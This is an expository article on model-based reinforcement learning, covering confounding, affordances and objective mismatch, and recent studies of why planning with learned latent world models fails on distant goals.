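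A richer training signal might help. EfficientZero, a successor described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also trains the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the real next observation. He et al. suspect that such losses help a model generalise when data are scarce, but did not test them.

### When the model omits what guided the actions

A model can also go wrong by leaving out what guided the recorded actions, as with the earlier agent that brakes for obstacles. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* gives an example where the effect is easy to calculate.

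An agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. If the agent always hugs, its average reward in the forest is 0.25. If it looks first and hugs only the teddy, the average is 0.5, so staying at home is still the best choice.

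Suppose the recordings come from an agent that hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. A model that receives only the starting state and the actions learns the average reward over the agent's hugs. Nine in ten of those hugs were with a teddy, so the model predicts 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 for "visit the forest, then hug", and a planner using it leaves home. The better the recorded agent was at telling the bears apart, the more the model overestimates the reward for hugging.

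The proposed remedy doesn't require the model to predict what the bear looks like. It gives the model a summary z of whatever led to the recorded action. One choice for z is the action the agent intended before a random exploration step sometimes changed it. If the agent intends to hug every teddy and run from every grizzly, the recordings contain four cases:

| Intended action | Action taken | Reward |
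|---|---|---|
| Hug | Hug | 1 |
| Hug | Run | 0 |
| Run | Hug | −0.5 |
| Run | Run | 0 |

The model also learns that each intention occurs half the time. It can then predict the effect of an action chosen from outside:

E[r | do(a)] = Σ_z p(z) · E[r | z, a]

For "always hug" this gives the correct 0.25. The planner can also simulate following the intention, which gives 0.5. Both are less than 0.6, so it stays at home. Exploration is essential, because without it the recordings would not include cases where the agent did something it had not intended.

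The correction also helped in larger tests. In a simplified Pac-Man game, all models learned from data generated by the same trained policy, and searches using the uncorrected model earned visibly less reward. In a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or right, the corrected recurrent model predicted food at the end of about half its rollouts, which is the correct rate, while the uncorrected one predicted it too often.

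MuZero's model is vulnerable to confounding because Schrittwieser and colleagues compute its predictions from past observations and later actions alone. This does no harm in a deterministic environment that the agent can fully observe, since the starting state and the actions already determine every later observation. Jinke He and colleagues used only environments of that type, so confounding cannot explain the errors they found.

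### Modelling only the actions that matter

A model can be better if it leaves out situations in which the action would not have been useful. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) starts from an "intent", the result an action is supposed to have, such as moving left. In a given state, an action counts as an affordance if its actual result is close enough to the intent. Moving left is an affordance in an open room but not right beside the left wall. The model learns only the affordances, and the planner considers only those actions.

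With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the best plan in this reduced model falls short of the best possible one by at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) · [2γε + √(log(2|AF||Π| / δ) / 2n)]

Here ε is the allowed mismatch between intent and result, |AF| the number of affordances, |Π| the number of policies that could be optimal with them, and n the amount of data. Fewer affordances make the square root smaller, so the model needs less data, but they may require a looser match between intents and results. In a test on a 19×19 grid with 25 to 200 recorded trajectories, planning worked best with a medium-sized set of affordances. With more data, larger sets worked better.

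Another experiment used a box divided by a wall. The recorded moves were at most 0.5 long, and the researchers then tested the models on moves of 0.75. An ordinary model predicted that the agent could pass through the wall. The restricted model made no prediction for that move because a separate classifier had ruled it out. For a move of 0.75 away from the wall, only one of five ordinary models predicted well, while all the restricted ones gave reasonable predictions. The two types had reached similar training losses, so the loss did not reveal this difference.

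The classifier could rule out the long move because shorter moves into the wall had also failed. It would probably miss the wheelspin, because every recorded push had worked.

The 2021 paper extended the idea to actions that last several steps, such as driving a taxi to a location and picking up a passenger. The task has 500 states and 75 such actions, which makes 37,500 state-action combinations. When Khetarpal and colleagues restricted the model by hand to the 4,000 combinations that end at one of the four destinations, it learned from much less data. Restricting only the planner, with a model trained on all the combinations, did not help. A learned classifier reduced the set to 2,000 combinations, and performance was still good. But the researchers had specified the intents in advance, and a set that is too small rules out goals. GLean's learned prior had a similar effect, keeping it from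 reaching points between the two regions it was trained on.

### Objective mismatch

Even within the situations a model covers, more accurate predictions need not lead to better actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the use of two separate objectives:

Training: maximise Σ log p(s' | s, a)
Control: maximise E[Σ r(s, a)]

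The training objective contains no reward, so it penalizes equally large errors equally, even if one ruins a plan and the other doesn't matter.

In one study, researchers trained 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated cheetah, all non-recurrent networks, and used each for planning with the cross-entropy method. Planning tended to earn more reward with models that were more accurate on recordings of successful runs, but reward had no clear relationship to accuracy on data from the whole range of states. Accuracy in the states that successful runs visit therefore seems to matter more for planning than overall accuracy.

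In another test, they took a cart-pole model that had allowed a controller to earn a reward of 176 and searched for changes to the model's last layer that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood of held-out data improved slightly. This shows that a more accurate model can lead to worse control, but not that ordinary training often produces such a model.

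Lambert and colleagues then gave more weight to training examples close to a successful run. This helped when data were limited, but using only examples very close to the run made the planner fragile. The weighting also requires knowing a good run in advance, which is usually what the planner is supposed to find.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) train the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the expected reward, in *Mismatched No More*. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones. The model learns to make its transitions look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where they don't. The method was competitive with earlier ones and did better on some tasks where exploration is hard. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) still described how best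 to learn a model as an unresolved question.

### Finding the stage that fails

Prediction accuracy and control can diverge, and the right repair depends on which stage is at fault. The encoder may discard the information needed to compare outcomes, the transition network may mispredict them, or the planner may choose badly despite good predictions. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) tested these stages separately in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They restored a simulator to the same state many times, ran different action sequences from it, and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones.

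For K sequences with predicted outcomes pⱼ and real outcomes zⱼ, the error splits exactly into two parts:

(1/K) Σⱼ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σⱼ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The bars denote averages over the sequences. The centre error, ‖p̄ − z̄‖², is the part of the error that all sequences share. The rest, the response error, measures mistakes about how the outcomes differ.

Suppose three pushes take a cart to positions 1, 2 and 3. One model predicts 6, 7 and 8, so its mean squared error is 25, all of it centre error. Another predicts 2 for every push, so its mean squared error is only 0.67, all of it response error. If the goal is at 10, a planner using the first model picks the best push, while a planner using the second has no basis for choosing. Centre error can also mislead a planner. If the goal is at 3, the first model's closest prediction is 6, so the planner picks the push that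 actually takes the cart to 1.

Min and colleagues compared four types of world model on four tasks, with 256 starting states per task and 300 action sequences per state. The centre error was the larger part of the prediction error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, replacing the predicted differences with the real ones improved both the ranking of plans and the quality of the best 30 more than correcting the centre did. Two of the six involved DreamerV3, the only recurrent model in the comparison. But in a separate study of LeWorldModel that executed the selected actions, correcting the centre worked better on Push-T and Reacher, so neither correction is better in every case.

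They also checked whether each model could have ranked the plans if its predictions had been perfect. They encoded the real outcomes and measured how well ranking them by latent distance from the goal matched ranking them by physical distance. LeWorldModel's rank correlation rose from 0.464 with predicted outcomes to 0.975 with real ones on Reacher, and from 0.193 to 0.631 on Push-T, so much of the ranking error on these tasks came from prediction. On the cube task, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes for all five model types tested, so better predictions alone would not have fixed the ranking. However, the candidate plans came from the last round of a CEM search and were probably already similar. A distance that can't rank them may still help to reject bad plans earlier in the search.

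The identified fault was hard to repair. Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's transition network with six objectives on four tasks, three times each. On Reacher, one objective reduced the response error by 8.4% relative to ordinary training, but the success rate with CEM changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. None of the new objectives tested with CEM clearly improved planning over ordinary training. A low error can even be a sign of failure, because latent states that are all nearly the same are easy to predict but useless for comparing plans. When the researchers removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its latent states spread out, the prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude and planning got worse on every task.

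In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's latent states preserve the effects of actions. They trained a small inverse model to recover the action from two successive encoded observations. Across models for the cube task, the inverse model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.81 with planning success, compared with 0.50 for prediction accuracy. They then trained new versions of LeWorldModel to make actions easier to recover from real transitions, from predicted ones, or from both. The table shows the results on the cube task, with inverse errors multiplied by 100.

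| Extra training on | Inverse error, real transitions | Inverse error, predicted transitions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.7 | 37 | 74% |
| Real transitions | 15.9 | 15 | 84% |
| Predicted transitions | 33.8 | 11 | 78% |
| Both | 15.4 | 9 | 84% |

Training on predicted transitions made the actions easy to recover from the model's own predictions, but much harder to recover from real transitions. A transition network receives the action as an input, so it can pass the action through to its output without predicting the action's real effect. The loss on real transitions, which acts only on the encoder, helped more. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the problem on the cube task is how the model represents outcomes.

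When several actions have the same effect, inverse error can be high even if the model is not at fault. A score based on inverse error also worked less well across model types. With settings chosen for LeWorldModel, it identified the better planner in only 69% of comparisons with DINO-WM, though adjusting one coefficient raised this to 90%.

### One goal or many

The usual objection to training every model for its task is that a model trained on prediction can serve goals nobody had in mind during training. DINO-WM and LeWorldModel learn without rewards and can plan towards a new goal image. A value-trained model can ignore whatever is unrelated to "the task of interest" (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021), but a new task may depend on that information. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), objective mismatch is often acceptable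 when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

Training a model on prediction does not guarantee that it will work for many tasks. Lambert and colleagues point out that engineers who build a single model for all tasks assume nearly unlimited data from the whole range of states and actions. A learning agent's data usually cluster around the task it is practising, so its model may be poor elsewhere even though its loss did not include a reward. A planner also needs a useful measure of distance to the goal, as shown by the models that Min and colleagues tested on the cube task.

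The difference between the two kinds of training shrinks as the number of goals grows. Grimm and colleagues show that adding policies and value functions to the requirements can only narrow the set of acceptable models. In a world with ten positions and two actions, a full table of transition probabilities contains 180 independent numbers. With the policies "always left" and "always right" and ten independent value functions, only the true table remains. A value-trained model that works for every goal must therefore predict every transition probability, which agrees with Richens and colleagues' result that competence at enough goals implies an accurate model.

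## How far ahead learned models can guide action

Min and colleagues compared a model's predictions with real outcomes to find out which part of a planner fails. A more drastic test replaces the learned model with the simulator, so every prediction is correct, and leaves the rest of the planner unchanged. Any remaining failures must have another cause, such as the search or the score it uses to compare plans. Several studies from 2026 ran this test or a similar one. Most of their predictors are transformers that work on image features, not recurrent networks in the classical sense, but the planner rolls them forward in the same way. The type of network makes no difference when the simulator replaces the model.

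### Ranking an expert's next move

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, asked how far away a target can be before a model stops being useful for choosing actions. They trained predictors on top of five existing image and video encoders, whose weights they left unchanged. They tested the predictors on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button.

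Each test starts at some point in a successful expert demonstration. The researchers take the expert's next K control steps, add 100 random action sequences of the same length, and run the model on all of them. The target is what the expert observed L steps later. The score of a sequence is the distance from the target to the closest imagined state:

J = min over k ≤ K of [1 − cos(ẑₜ₊ₖ, z_target)]

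Here ẑ is an imagined latent state, z_target is the encoded target, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's sequence. It is 0 if the expert's sequence always scores best and about 50 if the score is no better than guessing. The plannable range is the largest tested L at which the average percentile is at most 10.

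With five-step rollouts, this range was 5 to 10 steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. On recordings of a real robot arm, the range was 0 to 5 steps, but those steps differ in length from the ones above. The table shows expert percentiles for V-JEPA 2.1, the most consistent encoder, averaged over four door and drawer tasks.

| Rollout (K) | Target 5 steps ahead | 10 steps | 20 steps |
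|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.5 | 5.2 | 32.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| 20 steps | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

How far ahead a model can guide action depends on the planner's settings as well as on the model. The same network fails on targets 20 steps away with a short rollout but succeeds with a long one. In a drawer-closing task, scores from a five-step rollout were worse than guessing for targets 20 steps away, with about three quarters of the random sequences scoring better than the expert's.

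A predictor with 81 times as many parameters made better predictions but had the same range of 10 steps. Training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps raised the range from 5 to 10 steps, and training on 20-step rollouts did not raise it further.

Alrasheed and colleagues compared predictor sizes only with five-step rollouts, where the distance to the target already sets the limit. With longer rollouts, every predictor ranked the expert above the random sequences almost perfectly because random actions are easy to beat, so the test could not be used to compare predictor sizes. When the researchers instead used altered copies of the expert's own actions, the percentile for a 20-step rollout and target was 12 for moderate changes and 25 for small ones. A larger predictor might help with such close decisions, but they did not test this.

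### Perfect prediction and a distant target

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. The planner used CEM with five-step rollouts and replanned after every step. Each target was a point further along an expert's path through the same episode. The planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was 5 steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was 20 steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% of episodes at 20 steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped at that distance.

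The score counts getting closer to the goal as progress, even when it leads to a dead end. In the earlier example of a goal behind a wall, suppose the agent stands 1 unit in front of the wall, the goal is 1 unit behind it, and the only door is 6 units to the side. Each step covers 1 unit, and the planner looks five steps ahead. Walking up to the wall leaves the agent 1 unit from the goal, while five steps towards the door leave it about 5 units away. The planner therefore chooses the wall, even after replanning. The route through the door is about 12 units long, so a rollout would need 13 steps to show the agent reaching the goal.

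A robot arm has the same problem when it must move its gripper around an object before grasping it. Detours are only part of the explanation, because the distance to the goal fell almost steadily along the expert demonstrations. Another part is that when the target is out of reach, good and bad sequences end up at nearly the same distance from it. On one task, the best random sequence scored 40% better than the average one when the target was 5 steps ahead, but only 3% better when it was 20 steps ahead.

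Alrasheed and colleagues also let the learned model control the arm on all sixteen tasks, for 20 episodes each. The planner received only a picture of the finished task, except in the last row of the table.

| Target | New observations | Rollout | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished task | only the first | 5 steps | 23% |
| Finished task | only the first | 30 steps | 36% |
| Finished task | after every step | 5 steps | 30% |
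| Finished task | after every step | 30 steps, same computation | 47% |
| Finished task | after every step | 30 steps, six times the computation | 52% |
| Expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | after every step | 5 steps | 76% |

Replanning from new observations corrects the planner's starting point, but a five-step rollout still ends far from the goal. This may be why replanning added 7 points with short rollouts but 16 with long ones. Long rollouts helped even when the researchers cut the number of candidate plans from 100 to 17 to keep the computation the same.

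The subgoals in the last row came from an expert that had already solved the same episode, so the 76% is evidence that the model can follow a route but not that it can find one. Following the route required learned dynamics, since an untrained predictor given the same kind of subgoals succeeded in less than 1% of episodes in a related test.

Prediction errors seem to matter again once the target is within reach. On eight of the tasks, with targets 20 steps away and 20-step rollouts, planning with the learned model succeeded in 37% of episodes and planning with the simulator in 55%. But the two planners measured distance differently, so prediction errors may not explain the whole gap.

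### Counting steps instead of distance

Long rollouts are costly and let errors build up, so another option is to keep the rollout short and change the score.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, independently rebuilt LeWorldModel and tested it on TwoRoom, where a point moves through two rooms connected by a door. With CEM, it reached 94% of goals 25 steps away and 26% of goals 100 steps away. These figures come from different sets of episodes, and the 100-step episodes may be unusually hard. Recordings are at most 101 frames long, so goals 100 steps away could come only from episodes in which the data-collecting agent ran out of time. But Singh also tested LeWorldModel's original weights on a fixed set of 50 episodes, and changing only how the goal was chosen lowered success from 84% to 8%.

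In a second paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), Singh traced the failures to the planner's score, the squared distance between latent states. This distance stops rising once two points are about 80 units apart and falls slightly beyond 120, so moving away from a distant goal can improve the score. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started. The predictions were good enough for planning. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner used at most 25 steps.

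A linear probe could read the agent's position from the latent states almost perfectly, so Singh kept the model and tried two other scores. One was the distance between the positions that the probe read. The other came from a small network trained to estimate how many steps apart two frames of a recording were. The table also shows how much higher each score is for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for two points equally far apart in the same room.

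| Score | Extra charge for the wall | Success at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% |
| Learned number of steps | +24% | 98% |

The learned step count measured spatial distance less accurately than the decoded positions did, but it partly accounted for the detour through the door. In the wall example, a perfect step count would fall from about 12 to 7 after five steps towards the door and stay at about 12 if the agent walked up to the wall. A five-step rollout would then be enough to choose the door.

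Planning can therefore work for goals far beyond the rollout if the score estimates how many steps remain. Sommer and Schilling's learned cost also estimates steps, and it similarly helped CEM in a task with a doorway. Alrasheed and colleagues did not see this benefit on Meta-World, where scores learned from demonstrations did no better than plain distance.

Singh's results show one way a learned score can fail. With LeWorldModel's original weights, success at 100 steps was 14% with latent distance, 70% with decoded positions and 34% with the learned step count. That version's predictions were less accurate, and the small network that estimates step counts was inaccurate on the predicted states, even after Singh included such states in its training. All these results come from one simple environment and one training run per model.

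### Plans that the search never tried

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, attribute failures on the same task to the search. They gave CEM the true dynamics but kept the latent distance and the usual 9,000 rollouts per plan. Success was 85.5% on TwoRoom, compared with 87.7% for the learned model, and 76.8% on a cube-pushing task, compared with 66.2%. In 86 of the 87 failed TwoRoom episodes and 127 of the 139 failed cube episodes, none of the recorded candidates reached the goal.

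Starting the search with the actions from a similar demonstration raised the learned model's success rate to 98.2% on TwoRoom and 88.3% on the cube task. On Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, it lowered the success rate from 83.2% to 64.8%.

These results don't rule out a fault in the score, because a misleading score could also have steered CEM away from every good plan. Gao and colleagues report that whenever some candidates reached the goal, the score nearly always ranked one of them first. But in those cases 93% to 95% of the candidates reached it, so a random choice would have worked almost as well. Their success rates on TwoRoom also resemble those for goals 25 steps away, where changing the score made little difference in Singh's tests. The two diagnoses may therefore apply to goals at different distances.

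Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, used a test that separates the two causes more cleanly. It requires a failed task with a known solution a*. If c is the planner's predicted cost and C the set of candidates it tried, the failure is a search failure when

c(a*) < min c(a), for a in C

If the cost ranks the solution above every candidate the planner tried, the failure is in the search, which never found the solution. Otherwise, the cost ranked some candidate at least as high as the solution, and the failure is in the scoring. The table counts both kinds as CEM failures.

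| Task | Model | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 29 | 5 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 23 | 5 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 19 | 6 |
| Meta-World | DINO-WM | 0 | 67 |

When Jia and colleagues computed the distance to the goal from real outcomes on Meta-World, it was smaller for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. With predicted outcomes, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The distance was therefore a good guide, and the predictions were at fault. Alrasheed and colleagues, using the same benchmark, instead blamed the score.

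The choice of tasks can explain the disagreement. In the usual protocol, the Meta-World goal is 100 steps away, which no plan of the tested length can reach. Jia and colleagues built short tasks whose goals lie within the rollout. When a plan can reach the goal, distance to the goal works well as a score, and prediction errors become the main obstacle.

Their diagnosis also predicted when more search would help. With four times as many candidates, DINO-WM solved 70 of 96 Push-T problems instead of 62. On Meta-World it solved 43 of 112 instead of 45, which fits the earlier evidence that a longer search can exploit a model's errors. The cause of failure can also change within a task. As the researchers reduced the numerical precision of the stored Push-T predictors, most failures eventually became scoring failures. Doubling the distance to the goal turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring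 failures.

### Subgoals from a slower model

Nearby subgoals helped most in Alrasheed and colleagues' tests, but a robot rarely has an expert to supply them. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner that produces its own. A second model predicts the result of a stretch of actions at once, and a network compresses each stretch into a few numbers, called a macro-action. CEM searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first state predicted along that plan then becomes the subgoal for an ordinary planner, which searches for the individual actions. Both levels replan as new observations arrive.

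On Push-T with DINO-WM, the hierarchy made little difference for goals 25 steps away, raising success from 84% to 89%, but it raised success from 55% to 78% at 50 steps and from 17% to 61% at 75 steps. A real robot arm was also tested on picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere, with only a picture and the arm's final position as its goal. It succeeded in 70% of 50 trials with the hierarchy and in none without it. This task requires a detour because the arm has to fetch the cup before it can move towards the final position.

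*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that takes no actions as input to predict the next subgoal from the current state, so the planner doesn't need a picture of the goal.

In both designs, the planner still depends on distances between latent states. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level of a hierarchy its own latent states, and each level predicts twice as far per step as the one below it. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to find its way through a maze using images.

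To find out what the new latent states contributed, they also planned with the lowest level alone and measured the distance to the goal in a higher level's latent states. The table shows each model's best result.

| Levels in the model | Lowest level plans alone, higher-level distance | All levels plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 39% |
| 3 | 22% | 73% |
| 4 | 27% | 63% |

The higher levels retained the robot's location in the maze but not the positions of its legs, which are hard to predict far ahead. At these levels, the distance to the goal rose smoothly along the corridors. At the lowest level, it was almost the same everywhere except near the goal, much like the flat score in TwoRoom. A better distance alone raised success only modestly. A three-level hierarchy in which all levels shared one kind of latent state succeeded only about half as often as the full model, so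 the gain depended on combining subgoals with better distances.

But performance on Push-T dropped with three levels, probably because the recordings were short and left the three-level model with only 58% of the training transitions available to the single-level model. The improvement from 18% to 73% was in a simulated maze. On recordings of real robots, the researchers could only compare planned movements with those of the human operators.

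In mazes of this kind, *Skill-JEPA* (2026) found that three world models reached only goals one cell away when planning over individual actions. Planning over learned skills, which are compressed action sequences, also reached more distant goals, but success fell from 71–90% for goals one cell away to 3–11% for goals four cells away.

Even with good subgoals, a hierarchical planner's success depends on the random plans from which its search starts. *CriticJEPA* describes three runs of the three-level planner on the same 50 maze tasks, with different random starting plans. The runs solved 68%, 80% and 68% of the tasks, but 92% of the tasks were solved in at least one run. Failed attempts placed 2.3% of their subgoals inside walls, compared with 0.9% for successful ones. The researchers trained a network on recordings to propose plans at every level, and used the unchanged world model only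 to choose among them. This reduced the share of subgoals inside walls from 2.3% to 0.3%.

### Choosing among a policy's proposals

Alrasheed and colleagues also tested a world model as a way to choose among actions proposed by an existing robot policy. They used π₀, a vision-language-action model, which maps images and a written instruction to actions. At every control step, π₀ proposed eight action sequences. The world model predicted the outcome of each over five steps, and the robot carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted outcome was closest to a subgoal. The success rate on the sixteen Meta-World tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and it did not fall on any task.

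The world model received subgoals from an expert, which gave it an advantage over the policy. The subgoals were not enough by themselves, since an untrained predictor with the same subgoals and proposals did worse than the policy alone. On the seven tasks where the policy had the most room for improvement, using the learned model to evaluate proposals achieved 82% of the gain from using the simulator.

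Jia and colleagues found much less benefit from letting a model choose. On Meta-World, they gave DINO-WM 30 action sequences from similar demonstrations for each task. The sequences it chose solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 45% for sequences chosen at random. Averaging the 30 sequences without using the model solved 76%, although this worked only because the researchers had selected them using the hand's final position. Their robot carried out a whole 30-step sequence without a new observation. Alrasheed and colleagues' robot chose again after every control step and always had a subgoal within the rollout, so the model's errors probably did less harm.

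A world model that only chooses among a policy's proposals is also limited by the quality of those proposals. On variants of the familiar tasks, the model's choices raised the policy's success rate from 25% to 49%, but CEM, which used the same model and the same kind of subgoals to search for its own actions, reached 99%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the model's choices raised success only from 2.5% to 6.2%, and CEM reached just 10%.
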